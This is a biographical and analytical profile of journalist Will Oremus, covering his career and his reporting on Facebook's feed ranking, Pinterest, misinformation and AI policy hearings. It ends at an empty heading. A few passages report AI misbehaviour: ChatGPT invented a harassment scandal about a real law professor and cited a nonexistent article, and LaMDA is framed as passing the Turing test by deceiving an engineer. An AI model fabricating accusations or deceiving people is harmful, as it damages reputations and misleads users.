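# Will Oremus: his career and his reporting on technology and AI

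## From local news to The Atlantic

Will Oremus is an American journalist who has covered technology for general readers since 2012, first at the online magazine Slate, then at OneZero, published by the blogging platform Medium, and from 2021 at the Washington Post. The Atlantic hired him in March 2026. For much of that time he wrote about technology people already used, such as Facebook's feed and Amazon's voice assistant, and about the rules on what users may post. He brought the same interests to artificial intelligence, and at the Post he covered Senate hearings on AI, the fight over state AI laws and the AI industry's effort to scan millions of books.

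Oremus writes about AI for people outside the field, and for part of his time at the Post he also wrote a newsletter on technology policy. His articles are therefore a good record of how the public and policymakers in Washington learned about AI.

### Columbus, Stanford, Palo Alto

Oremus grew up in Columbus, Ohio, where his first full-time job was in a call center, helping people fix their dial-up internet connections. Most of what is public about his early life comes from a hiring announcement by two Washington Post editors, Zachary Goldfarb and Christina Passariello. Chris Roush (2021) reprinted it on Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalists, under the title *Washington Post hires Oremus as tech news analysis reporter*.

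Oremus took a bachelor's degree in philosophy at Stanford and a master's in politics at Columbia, according to the Post's editors. *The Atlantic hires Oremus to cover tech* (Roush, 2026) instead lists two bachelor's degrees, one from each university. The Post's version is the better one to trust because it came from his employer and names the subjects as well as the degrees. A later Talking Biz News item also lists the master's, but it borrows so much of the Post's wording that it is hardly independent confirmation.

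Neither of his degrees is technical, and the call center is the only job on his published record where he worked with technology rather than writing about it. His first known journalism job was as a local news reporter at the Palo Alto Daily News, a small paper in the Silicon Valley city next to Stanford. He later served on the board of visitors of Columbia's journalism school and wrote freelance stories for the New York Times and The Atlantic.

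### Slate and "If Then"

Slate is an online magazine of politics, current affairs and culture. It launched in 1996 with Microsoft's backing, and the Washington Post Company bought it in 2004. Goldfarb and Passariello say Oremus began covering technology in 2012, and by January 2013 Slate was listing him as a staff writer. An archived copy of his author page from that month lists ten items from January 14 to January 23, including three on the last day.

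Nine of the ten ran under Future Tense, a joint project of Slate, Arizona State University and the think tank New America on how new technologies affect society, policy and culture. That focus made it an unusual place to learn the beat, since a writer for a gadget site spends much of the week judging whether products work.

Oremus's best-known early piece had little to do with technology. It was an interactive feature, published by Slate during the 2012 presidential campaign, that drew the contest as a literal horse race. It made fun of political reporters, who use "horse-race coverage" as a usually disparaging term for stories about who is ahead. The feature earned Oremus a nomination for a National Magazine Award, one of the main prizes in American magazine journalism, according to the Post's announcement. MediaPost's *'Washington Post' Hires Will Oremus As A Technology Writer* repeats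 the nomination in nearly the same words, so the Post is the only source for the claim.

Slate's *Recently by Will Oremus* lists 1,635 items under his name, some of them shared with a colleague. If he began in early 2012, he averaged more than four a week for seven years. The last 18, published between February 20 and April 8, 2019, are a fair sample. He wrote ten of them alone, including four about Facebook. The others covered Apple's AirPods, a new Tesla, whether to trust a VPN (a service that hides a user's internet traffic), and the history of tournament brackets. One praised two British lords for their definition of "algorithm".

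He wrote the other eight, roughly one a week, with April Glaser, a Slate technology writer. The two also hosted a roughly weekly podcast, "If Then". In a trailer, Slate described it as "a podcast about technology, society, and power" and said the hosts "don't always agree". The trailer gives no year, but there are episodes from early 2018, so the podcast probably started on November 2, 2017. By then Oremus had become the magazine's senior technology writer, the title he has in PodSearch's podcast directory listing, *If Then*.

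The two hosts usually discussed the week's news, and an interview followed. Slate's *Alexa, How Do You Really Work?* (2018) is typical. Glaser and Oremus first discussed Sinclair Broadcasting, the largest owner of American television stations, which had made its local anchors read a script that echoed Donald Trump's talking points. They also covered Trump's complaints about Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and owner of the Washington Post, and the unusual way the music service Spotify had just gone public. Oremus then interviewed Al Lindsay, the Amazon vice president in charge of the software behind the voice assistant Alexa. He asked how Alexa worked, what it meant for privacy, and why it had recently been frightening its owners by laughing for no apparent reason. Lindsay thought the privacy worries were misplaced.

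The podcast could get senior guests. In March 2018 Adam Mosseri, then head of Facebook's News Feed, gave it a long interview about news in the feed, the situation in Myanmar, and how open Facebook should be about its algorithms. Meta's *News Feed Chief Sits Down With Slate* (2018) directed readers to the interview from the company's corporate site. Companies seldom promote interviews that embarrassed them, so the notice is better evidence of the podcast's access than of how hard its hosts pressed their guests.

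Oremus left Slate in the spring of 2019. His last solo article as a regular contributor appeared on March 29 and his last regular piece with Glaser on April 8. He returned to the podcast as a guest on June 26, and Slate's *When Tech Journalism Took A Critical Turn* (2019) calls him Glaser's "former co-host". The episode was about why reporters had become so much more critical of technology companies, a change that had taken place largely during his years at the magazine. Slate eventually used the podcast's feed for a new program, "What Next: TBD", hosted by Lizzie O'Leary.

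### OneZero and Pattern Matching

After Slate, Oremus went to work for Medium, a platform on which anyone can publish. For a few years, Medium also paid professional editors and writers to run magazines on it, including OneZero, which covered technology and science. OneZero was still new when Oremus left Slate. Roush (2019) called it Medium's "new tech publication" in *Quartz's Gershgorn hired by Medium to write for its tech publication*, published on May 29 of that year. Oremus joined OneZero as a senior writer, probably within weeks or months of that date.

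At OneZero, Oremus had room for longer work. To show Post readers what he could do, Goldfarb and Passariello picked two features from these years: one on hiding the public counts of likes and followers on social media, and one on how Pinterest decides what to recommend. By the end of his time there, he was also writing a weekly newsletter, Pattern Matching, though it is less clear when it began. For the newsletter, he had to decide each week which events mattered and why, and the Post soon hired him to do much the same thing at a newspaper's pace.

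His work from this period also covered subjects outside technology. In April 2020, he explained on WNYC, a New York public radio station, that the pandemic's toilet paper shortage came from the way supply chains work, according to the station's list of his appearances, *Will Oremus appears in the following*. He traced what looked like mass irrationality to the system behind it, as he tends to do when writing about social media.

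OneZero's staff did not stay long. Its editor in chief, Damon Beres, took a buyout, and his last day was April 7, 2021. In a farewell that Talking Biz News quoted, he wrote that "the company follows a new path forward". On April 23, Slate published a one-off article by Oremus about the newsletter company Substack's effect on the media. The Post announced on May 27 that it had hired him.

### The Post's news analysis writer

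He started at the Post on June 21, 2021, in what Goldfarb and Passariello called "the new role of technology news analysis writer". The paper was expanding its technology coverage at the time. MediaPost reported that the Post had added eight positions earlier that year, bringing the team to 35 reporters, editors and video journalists, after adding 11 jobs and a San Francisco bureau in 2018. The section's readership had grown 40 percent in 2020.

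News analysis falls between a plain news report and an opinion column. If a social network starts showing users fewer posts from news outlets, a news reporter confirms the change and gets the company's comment, while a columnist may argue that it is a disgrace. The analysis writer has to find out why the company did it, who gains or loses, and how it fits with what the company did before. This has to be done while people still care, which may mean the same afternoon. The editors also wanted him to write "features that scrutinize influential ideas and products", for which he would have more time.

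An analysis writer's job is to draw conclusions, and a conclusion about a company's motives is harder for readers to check than a quotation or a date. When reading Oremus's Post articles, it helps to distinguish what he reports from what he infers.

At some point after he joined the Post, Oremus also took on a newsletter. Talking Biz News reported in an undated notice that he was joining Cristiano Lima-Strong as co-writer of the Technology 202, or "Tech 202", which, like other Post policy newsletters, was named after Washington's area code. By May 2025 he was writing a newsletter called Tech Brief. He then described his beat on Bluesky as "online speech and tech policy", which is narrower than the job he had been hired for and closer to government. Tech Brief may be the Technology 202 under a later name, since both came from the Post and he wrote for both, but neither the notice nor his Bluesky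 profile connects them.

On Bluesky that month, Oremus linked to his newsletter with news of a clause Republicans had put into a budget bill. The clause would have voided every state law on AI and barred new ones for ten years, and a House committee was due to take up the bill that same day. For a lobbyist or a congressional aide, an account of the clause was very useful that morning and much less so a week later. Unlike his analysis job, which had involved explaining events after they happened, the newsletter often had to reach its readers before a vote.

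### The move to The Atlantic

On February 4, 2026, the Post's executive editor, Matt Murray, told staff on a call that cuts would reach every newsroom department. *A Dismantling of the Washington Post* (2026), in the Columbia Journalism Review, reported that the paper was closing its sports department and books section and suspending its podcast Post Reports. More than 300 journalists left. Oremus kept his job in the cuts but chose to leave.

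Roush reported the move on March 30. The Atlantic hired four Post journalists at once: Oremus, the White House bureau chief Matt Viser, and the culture reporters Kelsey Ables and Janay Kingsberry. All four had survived the Post's February layoffs, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Upheaval Redraws the DC Media Map*. Jeffrey Goldberg, The Atlantic's editor in chief, told TheWrap that if the Post's owner and managers were going to drive away their best people, "I'm more than happy to give them a home." By then the magazine had hired roughly 30 Post journalists in a couple of years, and its newsroom had more than 200 people.

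The Atlantic hired Oremus to report on what people believe and how they come to believe it, with AI as one part of that, which is a broader brief than the one he gave himself on Bluesky. Its announcement, as quoted in Briefly's *The Atlantic Hires Kelsey Ables, Janay Kingsberry, Will Oremus, and Matt Viser*, credits him with "authoritative work about technology and the fracturing of reality" and says he will continue it as a staff writer. Roush lists three Post stories behind that phrase: the book-scanning investigation, which is the only one about the AI industry; a profile of a policeman who spent a month in jail for posting a meme about the conservative activist Charlie Kirk; and a story about the conspiracy theories that spread after a hurricane devastated part of North Carolina.

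Laurene Powell Jobs, the widow of Apple's Steve Jobs, owns The Atlantic through her company, Emerson Collective. Goldberg says she does not subsidize the magazine and requires it to make a profit, which she lets it reinvest. Oremus has worked for years at publications owned by technology companies or by people with technology money. Medium was itself a platform that a technology reporter might cover, and Bezos has owned the Post since 2013, so anything Oremus wrote there about Amazon was about the company his paper's owner had founded. This ownership is relevant to readers of his articles on Amazon or Apple, although nothing in the public record suggests that an owner steered his reporting.

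## How he explains platforms and what people believe online

In January 2016 Slate published Oremus's cover story *Who Controls Your Facebook Feed*, about the News Feed, the stream of posts that users see when they open the app. The story opened by reporting that an average user's friends, groups and pages produced more than 1,500 posts a week, and for some users as many as 10,000, but that most people saw only the top few hundred. Facebook's ranking algorithm, which scores and orders posts, determined which ones they saw. Oremus wanted to know who decided how the algorithm worked, and Facebook let him visit its news feed team in Menlo Park, California, to ask.

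Facebook kept a close eye on Oremus. Tom Alison, the feed's director of engineering, walked him to the bathroom and waited outside. The blurb for *The Heavily Guarded Facebook Algorithm*, an episode of Slate's podcast The Gist, also mentions the incident. Alison would not say much about the code, but he explained at a whiteboard what it did. He wrote down 4, 1, 3, 2, 5 and showed how a computer can sort the numbers by comparing neighbors, swapping any pair in the wrong order, and repeating until no swaps are needed. Facebook uses a faster method, but sorting is easier than giving each post a number to sort by. For every post, Facebook's software predicted how likely a particular user was to like it, click on it, comment, share it, hide it or mark it as spam. It used hundreds of variables and combined the predictions into a single "relevancy score" for that user and that post.

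Facebook itself doubted that a high score meant people wanted the post. Users pressed "like" on posts that begged for it, and they read sad news without pressing anything. The company showed some users their top post beside a lower-ranked one and asked which they preferred. It said their choices matched the ranking "sometimes" but declined to be more specific. In 2014 it started paying several hundred people in Knoxville, Tennessee, to come into an office and write a short paragraph about every story in their feeds. It later extended this panel across the country and overseas. The panelists' ratings confirmed a hunch that people who spent longer on a post than on others in their feed tended to be interested in it, even if they never pressed "like". In June 2015 Facebook said it was ranking such posts higher.

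"When the algorithm errs, humans are to blame," Oremus wrote, disagreeing with critics who treated the algorithm as if it had a mind of its own. SFist's *We all work for Facebook* (2016) drew a further worry from the feature, that a small group of engineers and designers in one office controlled the news intake of a billion people. Oremus's conclusion about human responsibility seems right, but most of his evidence came from people Facebook had allowed him to meet. They told him what went into the score but not how much each factor counted.

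### Five points for a reaction

In 2021, seventeen news organizations obtained redacted copies of internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had disclosed to the Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress. On October 26, The Washington Post published an article by Jeremy Merrill and Oremus headlined "Five points for anger, one for a 'like'". According to a summary Nieman Lab (2021) published the same day, Facebook had given users five new emoji reactions ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry"), and from 2017 its algorithm counted each as five likes.

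Merrill and Oremus found that one Facebook employee had warned that favoring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic material or low-quality news. A proposal that year to reduce the weight of reactions failed at the last moment, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*.

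*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report by Rachel Metz on the same documents, gives the full scale for early 2018. A like earned 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, a reply to an event invitation earned 15, and a "significant" comment earned 30. A comment of about five words could qualify as significant. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the people were, multiplying by 0.3 if they were strangers.

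In an invented example, one post is a photo of a new kitchen with 120 likes and 4 "love" reactions, and another is a story about a local tax with 30 likes and 40 "angry" reactions.

| Rule | Kitchen photo | Tax story |
|---|---|---|
| Every response counts 1 | 124 | 70 |
| Like 1, any reaction 5 (early 2018) | 120 + 20 = 140 | 30 + 200 = 230 |
| Like 1, "love" 2, "angry" 0 (late 2020) | 120 + 8 = 128 | 30 + 0 = 30 |

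Far more people responded to the kitchen post, but the tax story scores much higher under the 2018 rule. It would still score higher if all 40 of its reactions were "love". Four significant comments on the kitchen post would add 120 points, bringing its total to 260 and putting it back ahead.

The real feed is more complicated. It ranks posts by what each user will probably do, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains, so the points apply to predicted actions as well as past ones. With these weights, a 2 percent chance of an angry reaction counts as much as a 10 percent chance of a like. The feed also uses more than 10,000 variables, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

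Facebook had public and private reasons for the scale. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) told users that the company would favor posts that started conversations, especially among friends and family, and warned publishers that they might lose reach. Metz found that the company was privately worried because people were commenting, liking and resharing less. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful, and built the first version of the scale in just over a month. A spokeswoman told Metz that the new measure was no "sea change" and that Facebook had run three tests before launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Post that people will find ways to exploit any such system and that Facebook had a team working to limit the damage.

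In 2020 Facebook cut the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points and then planned to cut it to zero from about October. Metz found a planning document from that July showing that staff had asked the communications department whether zero or half a point would be more "externally defendable".

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* called Oremus one of the most thoughtful journalists around but complained that the headline, graphic and most of the text of the Post article left readers thinking Facebook had singled out anger for promotion. The libertarian Cato Institute added that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the rule gave a much bigger boost to posts people loved. Oremus replied that the bigger story was how arbitrary early choices, made for business reasons, become the normal way of doing things. Techdirt thought that was a better story than the one the Post had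 printed, but objected that Facebook had in fact changed the weights.

Techdirt is right about the headline. Cato's figure is also a fair correction to it, but it doesn't change the 2019 finding that posts that made people angry were worse than average, and those posts got the boost too. Oremus's reply also holds up fairly well, since all the reactions still had equal weight in December 2019, according to a note from that month that Metz found. If anything, the headline used the wrong number, because one significant comment was worth six angry faces. In November 2018, a Facebook researcher found that links with more negative comments under them got more clicks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had caused its posts to go from 50 percent negative to 80 percent. That is the party's own account, but it suggests that Facebook's formula could reward anger even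 without the angry emoji.

Researchers without leaked documents have to infer a platform's decisions from what users do. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) covers posts by 40 American news organizations. To separate Facebook's decisions from other causes, the researchers checked whether the publishers had been posting less and whether reactions to non-news posts had also changed.

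### Pinterest and the case for hiding the numbers

Pinterest, where people collect images on themed boards, had set the weights in its algorithm quite differently. *How Pinterest Built One Of the Most Successful Algorithms In Tech* (Oremus, 2019), a feature for OneZero, starts with the sign-up page. A new user who said she was a woman in her thirties got suggestions such as makeup and dinner recipes, while a man of the same age got woodworking and survival skills. Candice Morgan, the company's head of inclusion, told Oremus that users did not want Pinterest to guess their tastes from their demographics. He pointed out that Pinterest did so anyway, because newcomers who see nothing they like may never come back.

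Once users had signed up, Pinterest counted saving an image as a much stronger signal than clicking on it. Omar Seyal, its head of core product, explained that people save an outfit they may buy later but seldom save an inflammatory article about the president. Pinterest also played down interactions between friends, and it tested changes to the algorithm against a hand-picked list of reputable sites.

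These measures did not keep misinformation and spam off Pinterest. In 2017, Mike Caulfield, a media literacy expert, found that a new user with questions about vaccines could get from egg recipes to conspiracy theories in 14 minutes. Spammers put viral political memes on the same boards as T-shirts they were selling, because anyone who engaged with a meme would later see the shirts. Pinterest invited Caulfield to talk, and in August 2019 it restricted vaccine searches to material from major health organizations. It was also about to let users choose which past interests the algorithm should ignore, which would help someone who kept seeing wedding dresses after breaking off an engagement. Seyal had told the engineers to reduce complaints without worrying about user engagement, which barely changed in tests.

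Oremus is kinder to Pinterest than to Facebook, and perhaps too ready to believe it. A spokeswoman told him that Pinterest did not see disinformation campaigns like those on other platforms because its algorithm did not reward them. That is plausible, but the feature includes no outside data to test it, and Caulfield's experience suggests otherwise.

Oremus has written articles about demetrication, which means hiding the public counts of likes, shares and followers on social media. Ben Grosser, an artist at the University of Illinois, had been making software to do this since about 2012, and Oremus tried the Twitter version for Slate. In *Twitter Demetricator in Slate*, Grosser quotes Oremus's realization that he had been skimming past tweets with few likes and unconsciously adjusting each count for the size of the author's following. His experience shows how a count can affect what a person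 reads before any algorithm has learned from it, though it proves little about other people.

By July 2019, when Oremus profiled Grosser for OneZero, the heads of Twitter and Instagram were making similar arguments. Instagram was testing hidden like counts, and Mosseri, by then its head, hoped they would make the app feel less like a competition. Axios' *Tech companies target your sanity* (2019) reported that Instagram extended the test to the United States that November. Oremus reported that the companies had never credited Grosser, and he doubted that they had taken the idea to heart. He also reported Grosser's claim that Facebook had got his software removed from Google's Chrome store in 2016. Grosser's *Seven Years of Demetrication and its Influence on Big Tech* praised the article but offered to show any journalist the takedown request. His later *Why Instagram’s Like Hiding Saga is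 a PR Stunt* went further than Oremus had in criticizing Instagram.

### Where the toilet paper went

In *What everyone’s getting wrong about the toilet paper shortage*, which Marker, Medium's business magazine, published on April 2, 2020, Oremus examined how toilet paper reaches its users to explain a shortage that most people blamed on hoarders. Toilet paper makers serve two largely separate markets, one for homes and one for workplaces, schools, restaurants and hotels. With about 75 percent of Americans under stay-at-home orders, people were using the bathroom as often as before but nearly always at home, so households really did need more rolls.

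Production figures support his case. Fortune's *How the coronavirus exposed US supply chain flaws* reported that toilet paper machines ran at 99.8 percent of capacity in March, up from a normal 92, yet output rose only 8 percent. But 70 percent of grocery stores had already run out by March 23, when far fewer people were under orders to stay home, and a supply-chain consultant told Fortune that buying ahead alone can create a shortage. Panic buying probably emptied the shelves first, and the shift in demand then made them hard to refill.

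Mises Wire's *Freedom in Prices Ends Shortages. Even with Toilet Paper* raised an economic objection, arguing that the shortage would have ended if stores had been free to raise prices. Higher prices would have discouraged stockpiling and perhaps drawn some office rolls into shops. But they could not have increased production much, because the machines were already running at full capacity, so the two explanations are less opposed than Mises Wire suggests.

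### False stories and the people in them

Much of his later work at the Post was about false claims, including those about Hurricane Helene, which killed more than 200 people in September 2024. When On the Media interviewed him that October for *A Storm of BS In The Wake Of Hurricane Helene*, he had been documenting false stories about the relief effort, especially in North Carolina. Donald Trump was repeating one of the biggest, that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had diverted disaster money to migrants. WNYC's *Misinformation and Climate Change* calls that claim false. On another program, Oremus described antisemitic attacks on X against officials involved in the response, according to the podcast directory ivy.fm. Sharing conspiracy theories about the storm did not stop Cameron Hamilton from running FEMA for about four months in 2025 and later becoming Trump's nominee to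 lead it, as On the Media's *American Emergency* recounts.

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, ended its fact-checking program in the United States and adopted a system like X's, in which users write and rate corrections to one another's posts. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that the professional fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Oremus and Trisha Thadani spoke to people who knew X's system, some of whom compared it to whack-a-mole. Later that month Trump signed an order in which he accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to suppress speech in the name of fighting misinformation. Oremus told the radio program Marketplace Tech that the order showed Trump was still interested in content moderation, meaning platforms' decisions to remove, label or limit posts.

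The next month Elon Musk, who owned X and was leading the government's cost-cutting effort, attacked the news agency Reuters. *Trump and Musk Allege US Government Paid Mainstream Media Outlet Millions*, an article in the conservative Western Journal, describes the sequence of events. Reuters had published a critical story, and Musk asked on X how much government money it received. Another user posted a screenshot of a $9 million Defense Department contract with Thomson Reuters Special Services. The contract's description included the phrase "large scale social deception". Musk and Trump presented this as money paid to Reuters to deceive the public, which Reuters disputed. Contributors to the forum thread *"Active Social Engineering Defense" and "Large Scale Social Deception"* concluded that the work was meant to defend against deception and that the contractor produced no news.

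Oremus's article was headlined "Musk accused Reuters of 'social deception.' The deception was his." He discussed the case in On the Media's *Learning Elon Musk’s Media Playbook. Plus, Silicon Valley’s Rightwing Roots* (2025). The contract was real, so anyone who saw only the screenshot could easily believe the accusation. There is good evidence that Musk's reading of the contract was wrong, but "deception" implies that he knew it was wrong, which is harder to establish.

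In the case of the policeman who spent a month in jail over a Charlie Kirk meme, the authorities punished the person who posted it. In March 2026, shortly before leaving the Post, Oremus covered threats against a Times of Israel correspondent. Users of Polymarket, a site for betting on real events, had bet on a missile strike in Jerusalem, and the correspondent said that bettors had sent him death threats over his account of it.

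## What he has said about the risks of AI

Oremus was writing about machines that produce text long before ChatGPT. On March 17, 2014, an earthquake woke Ken Schwencke, a journalist and programmer at the Los Angeles Times. He found a short report on the quake already waiting on his computer and published it. His program, Quakebot, had taken the time, place and magnitude from a US Geological Survey alert and put them into a template. Oremus covered this for Slate (2014) and wasn't alarmed. He had been a local reporter, and he thought brief items about fires and homicides were so formulaic that a machine might as well write them. Quakebot couldn't interview anyone or look at the damage, though, and a false alert could set it off. By noon, the paper's staff had updated its item 71 times. Oremus wrote that newspaper jobs were in danger because readers and advertisers had moved online, not because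 of robots.

He was less relaxed about voice assistants. In a Slate feature, *Terrifyingly Convenient* (Oremus, 2016), he described asking Amazon's Alexa what a kinkajou was. Alexa correctly answered that it was a rainforest mammal but didn't mention that the answer came from Wikipedia, which he discovered later. A web search gives people a list of sites to choose from, but a voice assistant picks one source for them because nobody wants to hear a page of results read aloud. If it doesn't name the source, people can only decide whether to trust the assistant. Amazon replied that the Alexa phone app showed where answers came from, but it could not clearly explain how it chose Alexa's defaults, such as NPR for the news.

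In the same feature, Oremus assumed that nobody then alive would see a machine that could handle anything a person might say to it. That forecast now looks wrong, but he repeated his worry about unnamed sources when he discussed chatbots seven years later.

In June 2022, the Post reported that a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, had come to believe that the company's conversational AI, LaMDA, was sentient. Oremus responded on June 17 with an analysis, *Google's AI passed a famous test* (2022). In the test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. LaMDA had not formally taken the test, but it had convinced Lemoine. Oremus argued that the Turing test really measures deception. When he shared the article on Twitter, Oremus (2022) wrote that passing should count as "a red flag instead of an achievement". He also pointed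 out that two Google researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had warned the company two years earlier that people might take its AI for sentient. Both had since lost their jobs at Google.

### "Too smart" and "too dumb"

Oremus gave his fullest known statement on AI risk in May 2023, when Brooke Gladstone interviewed him for On the Media's *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*. Earlier that week, on May 16, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that governments would have to step in to limit the dangers as AI grew more capable, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*.

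He was struck by how gently the senators treated Altman. They usually berated the heads of social media companies, but they listened to Altman as if he were an independent expert there to educate them. Yet OpenAI had done more than any other company to push this kind of AI, and its release of ChatGPT had forced Google and Microsoft to respond with their own chatbots.

Oremus then described two ways of thinking about the dangers. AI safety, as he used the term, is about whether AI could become so capable that it escapes human control and kills us all. AI ethics is about how people might misuse AI, how it might deceive them, and what happens when companies let it make decisions it makes badly. Those in this second camp fear that AI is "too dumb" for the work people are giving it.

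Oremus used medical advice as an example. Someone who searches for symptoms on Google can see which site an answer comes from and consider its reputation. Someone who asks a chatbot can't tell whether it learned the answer from WebMD or from "some conspiracy quack's blog". He also worried that companies would replace workers with AI and discover too late that it was biased or not up to the job.

He thought the hearing had concentrated on far-off dangers and given too little attention to present ones. The more people think about how smart AI could become, he said, "the less you focus on all the ways it falls short today." In a post about the interview, Oremus went further and said that attention to long-term risks could make the immediate ones worse. The interview suggests how. Oremus agreed with Gladstone that the hearing was one of the best marketing campaigns AI had ever had. If Altman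 tells the Senate that his technology might destroy the world, he is also telling every executive watching that it is extremely powerful, and some of them may give it work it cannot do.

Altman had invited regulation, but Oremus named three kinds he did not want:

- **Copyright.** Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked whether a company could train a model on Garth Brooks's music and produce songs like his without paying him. Altman played down the concern. He did not mention, Oremus said, that AI companies had already trained their models on copyrighted work without consent.
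- **Disclosure of training data.** Gary Marcus, a New York University professor who was also testifying, wanted companies to reveal what their models had learned from, so that researchers could look for biases. Altman sidestepped the question.
- **Liability.** If a chatbot's medical or financial advice ruins or kills someone, the company that made it might have to pay. Altman did not think it should.

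All three would have cost OpenAI money or exposed how it worked. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana even asked whether Altman would be qualified to run a new AI regulator. Altman said he loved his current job but would happily recommend people. Oremus joked that it might not be regulatory capture, where an industry takes control of its regulator, "if you don't have to capture anything".

Oremus advised people following the news to "be wary of the hero narrative", in which the man building the leading AI systems will also save us from them. He wanted them to listen to other critics, including some the committee had not invited, such as the members of Google's ethical AI team who had written an early paper on the biases and energy use of large language models.

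Six months after ChatGPT's release, he said it would be "foolish" to claim that a super-smart AI could never do serious harm. But he objected to how much of the discussion such fears took up, and to who was leading it.

### Falsehoods and the cost of a chatbot

The following month, Oremus reported a reason the flaws of existing chatbots might last. In The Washington Post's *AI chatbots lose money every time you use them* (2023), University of Maryland computer scientist Tom Goldstein said that companies were not offering the public their best models because those cost too much to run.

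Oremus said in Marketplace's *Costs of AI spur quest for a cheaper chatbot* (2023) that training a model is expensive, but that in the long run a company spends far more on the computing needed to answer its users. Altman had put the cost of a ChatGPT conversation at a few cents. At three cents, one conversation each for 100 million users would cost $3 million. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic refused to discuss their costs with him.

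Oremus said that a company that loses money on every use of a free chatbot has more reason to make it cheaper to run than to make it better. OpenAI's newer model, GPT-4, was much less likely to make things up, but the free version of ChatGPT, which most people would try first, did not use it.

Those mistakes could hurt people who had never used a chatbot. That April, the Post had reported in *ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal* (2023) that a lawyer in California asked ChatGPT for a list of legal scholars who had sexually harassed someone. ChatGPT named Jonathan Turley, a real law professor, and described an incident on a class trip to Alaska. The trip never happened, and the Post article that ChatGPT cited as its source did not exist. Turley had sometimes asked news organizations for corrections, but ChatGPT had no editor for him to contact.

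Oremus told Marketplace that companies preoccupied with costs would have less energy for problems like this. This version of his argument about attention is more convincing because a company has a limited number of engineers and has to decide what they work on. It is harder to show that the public, or Congress, has to choose in the same way.

### Does one worry crowd out the other?

People who work on AI safety can answer that Congress can deal with both kinds of harm at once, often with the same law. Making companies liable for what their models do would cover both a chatbot that gives deadly medical advice and an AI agent that breaks into someone's computer. Outside testers can check for bias and dangerous abilities. If this argument is right, the people Oremus wanted to hear from and the people he thought were getting too much attention should often be allies.

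The hearing gives them some support. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), it opened with remarks on the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and social inequality. The remarks were a stunt, written by ChatGPT and read in a clone of Senator Richard Blumenthal's voice, but they were all about harms that Oremus put under AI ethics. Copyright, training data and liability also came up, which is how Oremus knew where Altman stood on them. He was right that two of the three witnesses, Altman and Christina Montgomery of IBM, worked for companies that sold AI. The third, Marcus, was a persistent critic of the industry.

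Events in Washington then offered a rough test of whether worrying about AI's long-term risks distracts from its present harms. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety", as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. The government's loss of interest in long-term risks did not make rules on bias and misinformation any easier to pass, as it should have if those fears had been getting in the way. Marcus (2025), in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, complained that Washington was doing nothing about AI-generated misinformation and had no coherent answer to AI-driven scams. He thought discrimination in hiring had probably become far worse. The new administration's general opposition to regulation explains most of this, so the question isn't settled, but the outcome does suggest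 that support for addressing long-term risks and support for addressing present harms rise and fall together.

The other reply is that although Altman had a product to sell, many of the people giving the same warning did not. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most celebrated researchers in the field, had left Google a few weeks before the hearing so that he could speak freely about losing control of AI. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. He said that both companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. It is hard to see that as marketing, especially since dozens of politicians in the United States and abroad called for new safety rules after the news broke, as Thompson (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*.

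"Nothing to sell" does not describe everyone, however. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement behind much of the work on AI safety, has grown too close to AI companies. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball goes further than Oremus did and says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. The industry did help spread it, but Hinton's and Coxon's warnings are difficult to explain that way, and a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it.

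Franzen's own view is closer to Oremus's. He worries less about AI killing humanity than about people using it to oppress and kill one another. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* takes the extreme risks seriously but also distrusts the companies, asking why anyone would give private firms so much power over the future.

### Altman's second hearing

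Oremus's suspicion of Altman looked more justified two years later, when Altman returned to Congress on May 8, 2025, for a hearing about beating China. Fortune (2025) reported that the lawmakers were mostly friendly and that Altman warned against letting ill-considered rules slow American AI down. In 2023 he had proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for powerful AI systems, but he now opposed making companies get government approval before releasing them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of human extinction from AI very seriously, accused Altman in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* of acting as if AI had no major downsides.

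Marcus, who sat beside Altman in 2023, wrote that he had believed Altman and probably should not have. He noted that OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI law while Altman was telling the Senate he wanted regulation. He also wrote that the company had since pressed for free training material and exemptions from copyright law. Those requests support what Oremus said about the rules Altman did not want.

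It fits less well with the joke about regulatory capture. Regulatory capture requires a regulator, and by 2025 Altman was arguing against the most important power one would have had. Marcus's explanation, that Altman is very good at telling people what they want to hear, fits both hearings better.

Oremus followed the second hearing for the Post. On Bluesky, he quoted Senator Ted Cruz's opening statement that the United States could not let even "supposedly benign" regulation choke innovation. Oremus did not say what he now thought of his own argument from 2023. The interview is best read as his view six months into the chatbot boom, and that view may well have changed since.

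### What the 2026 models did

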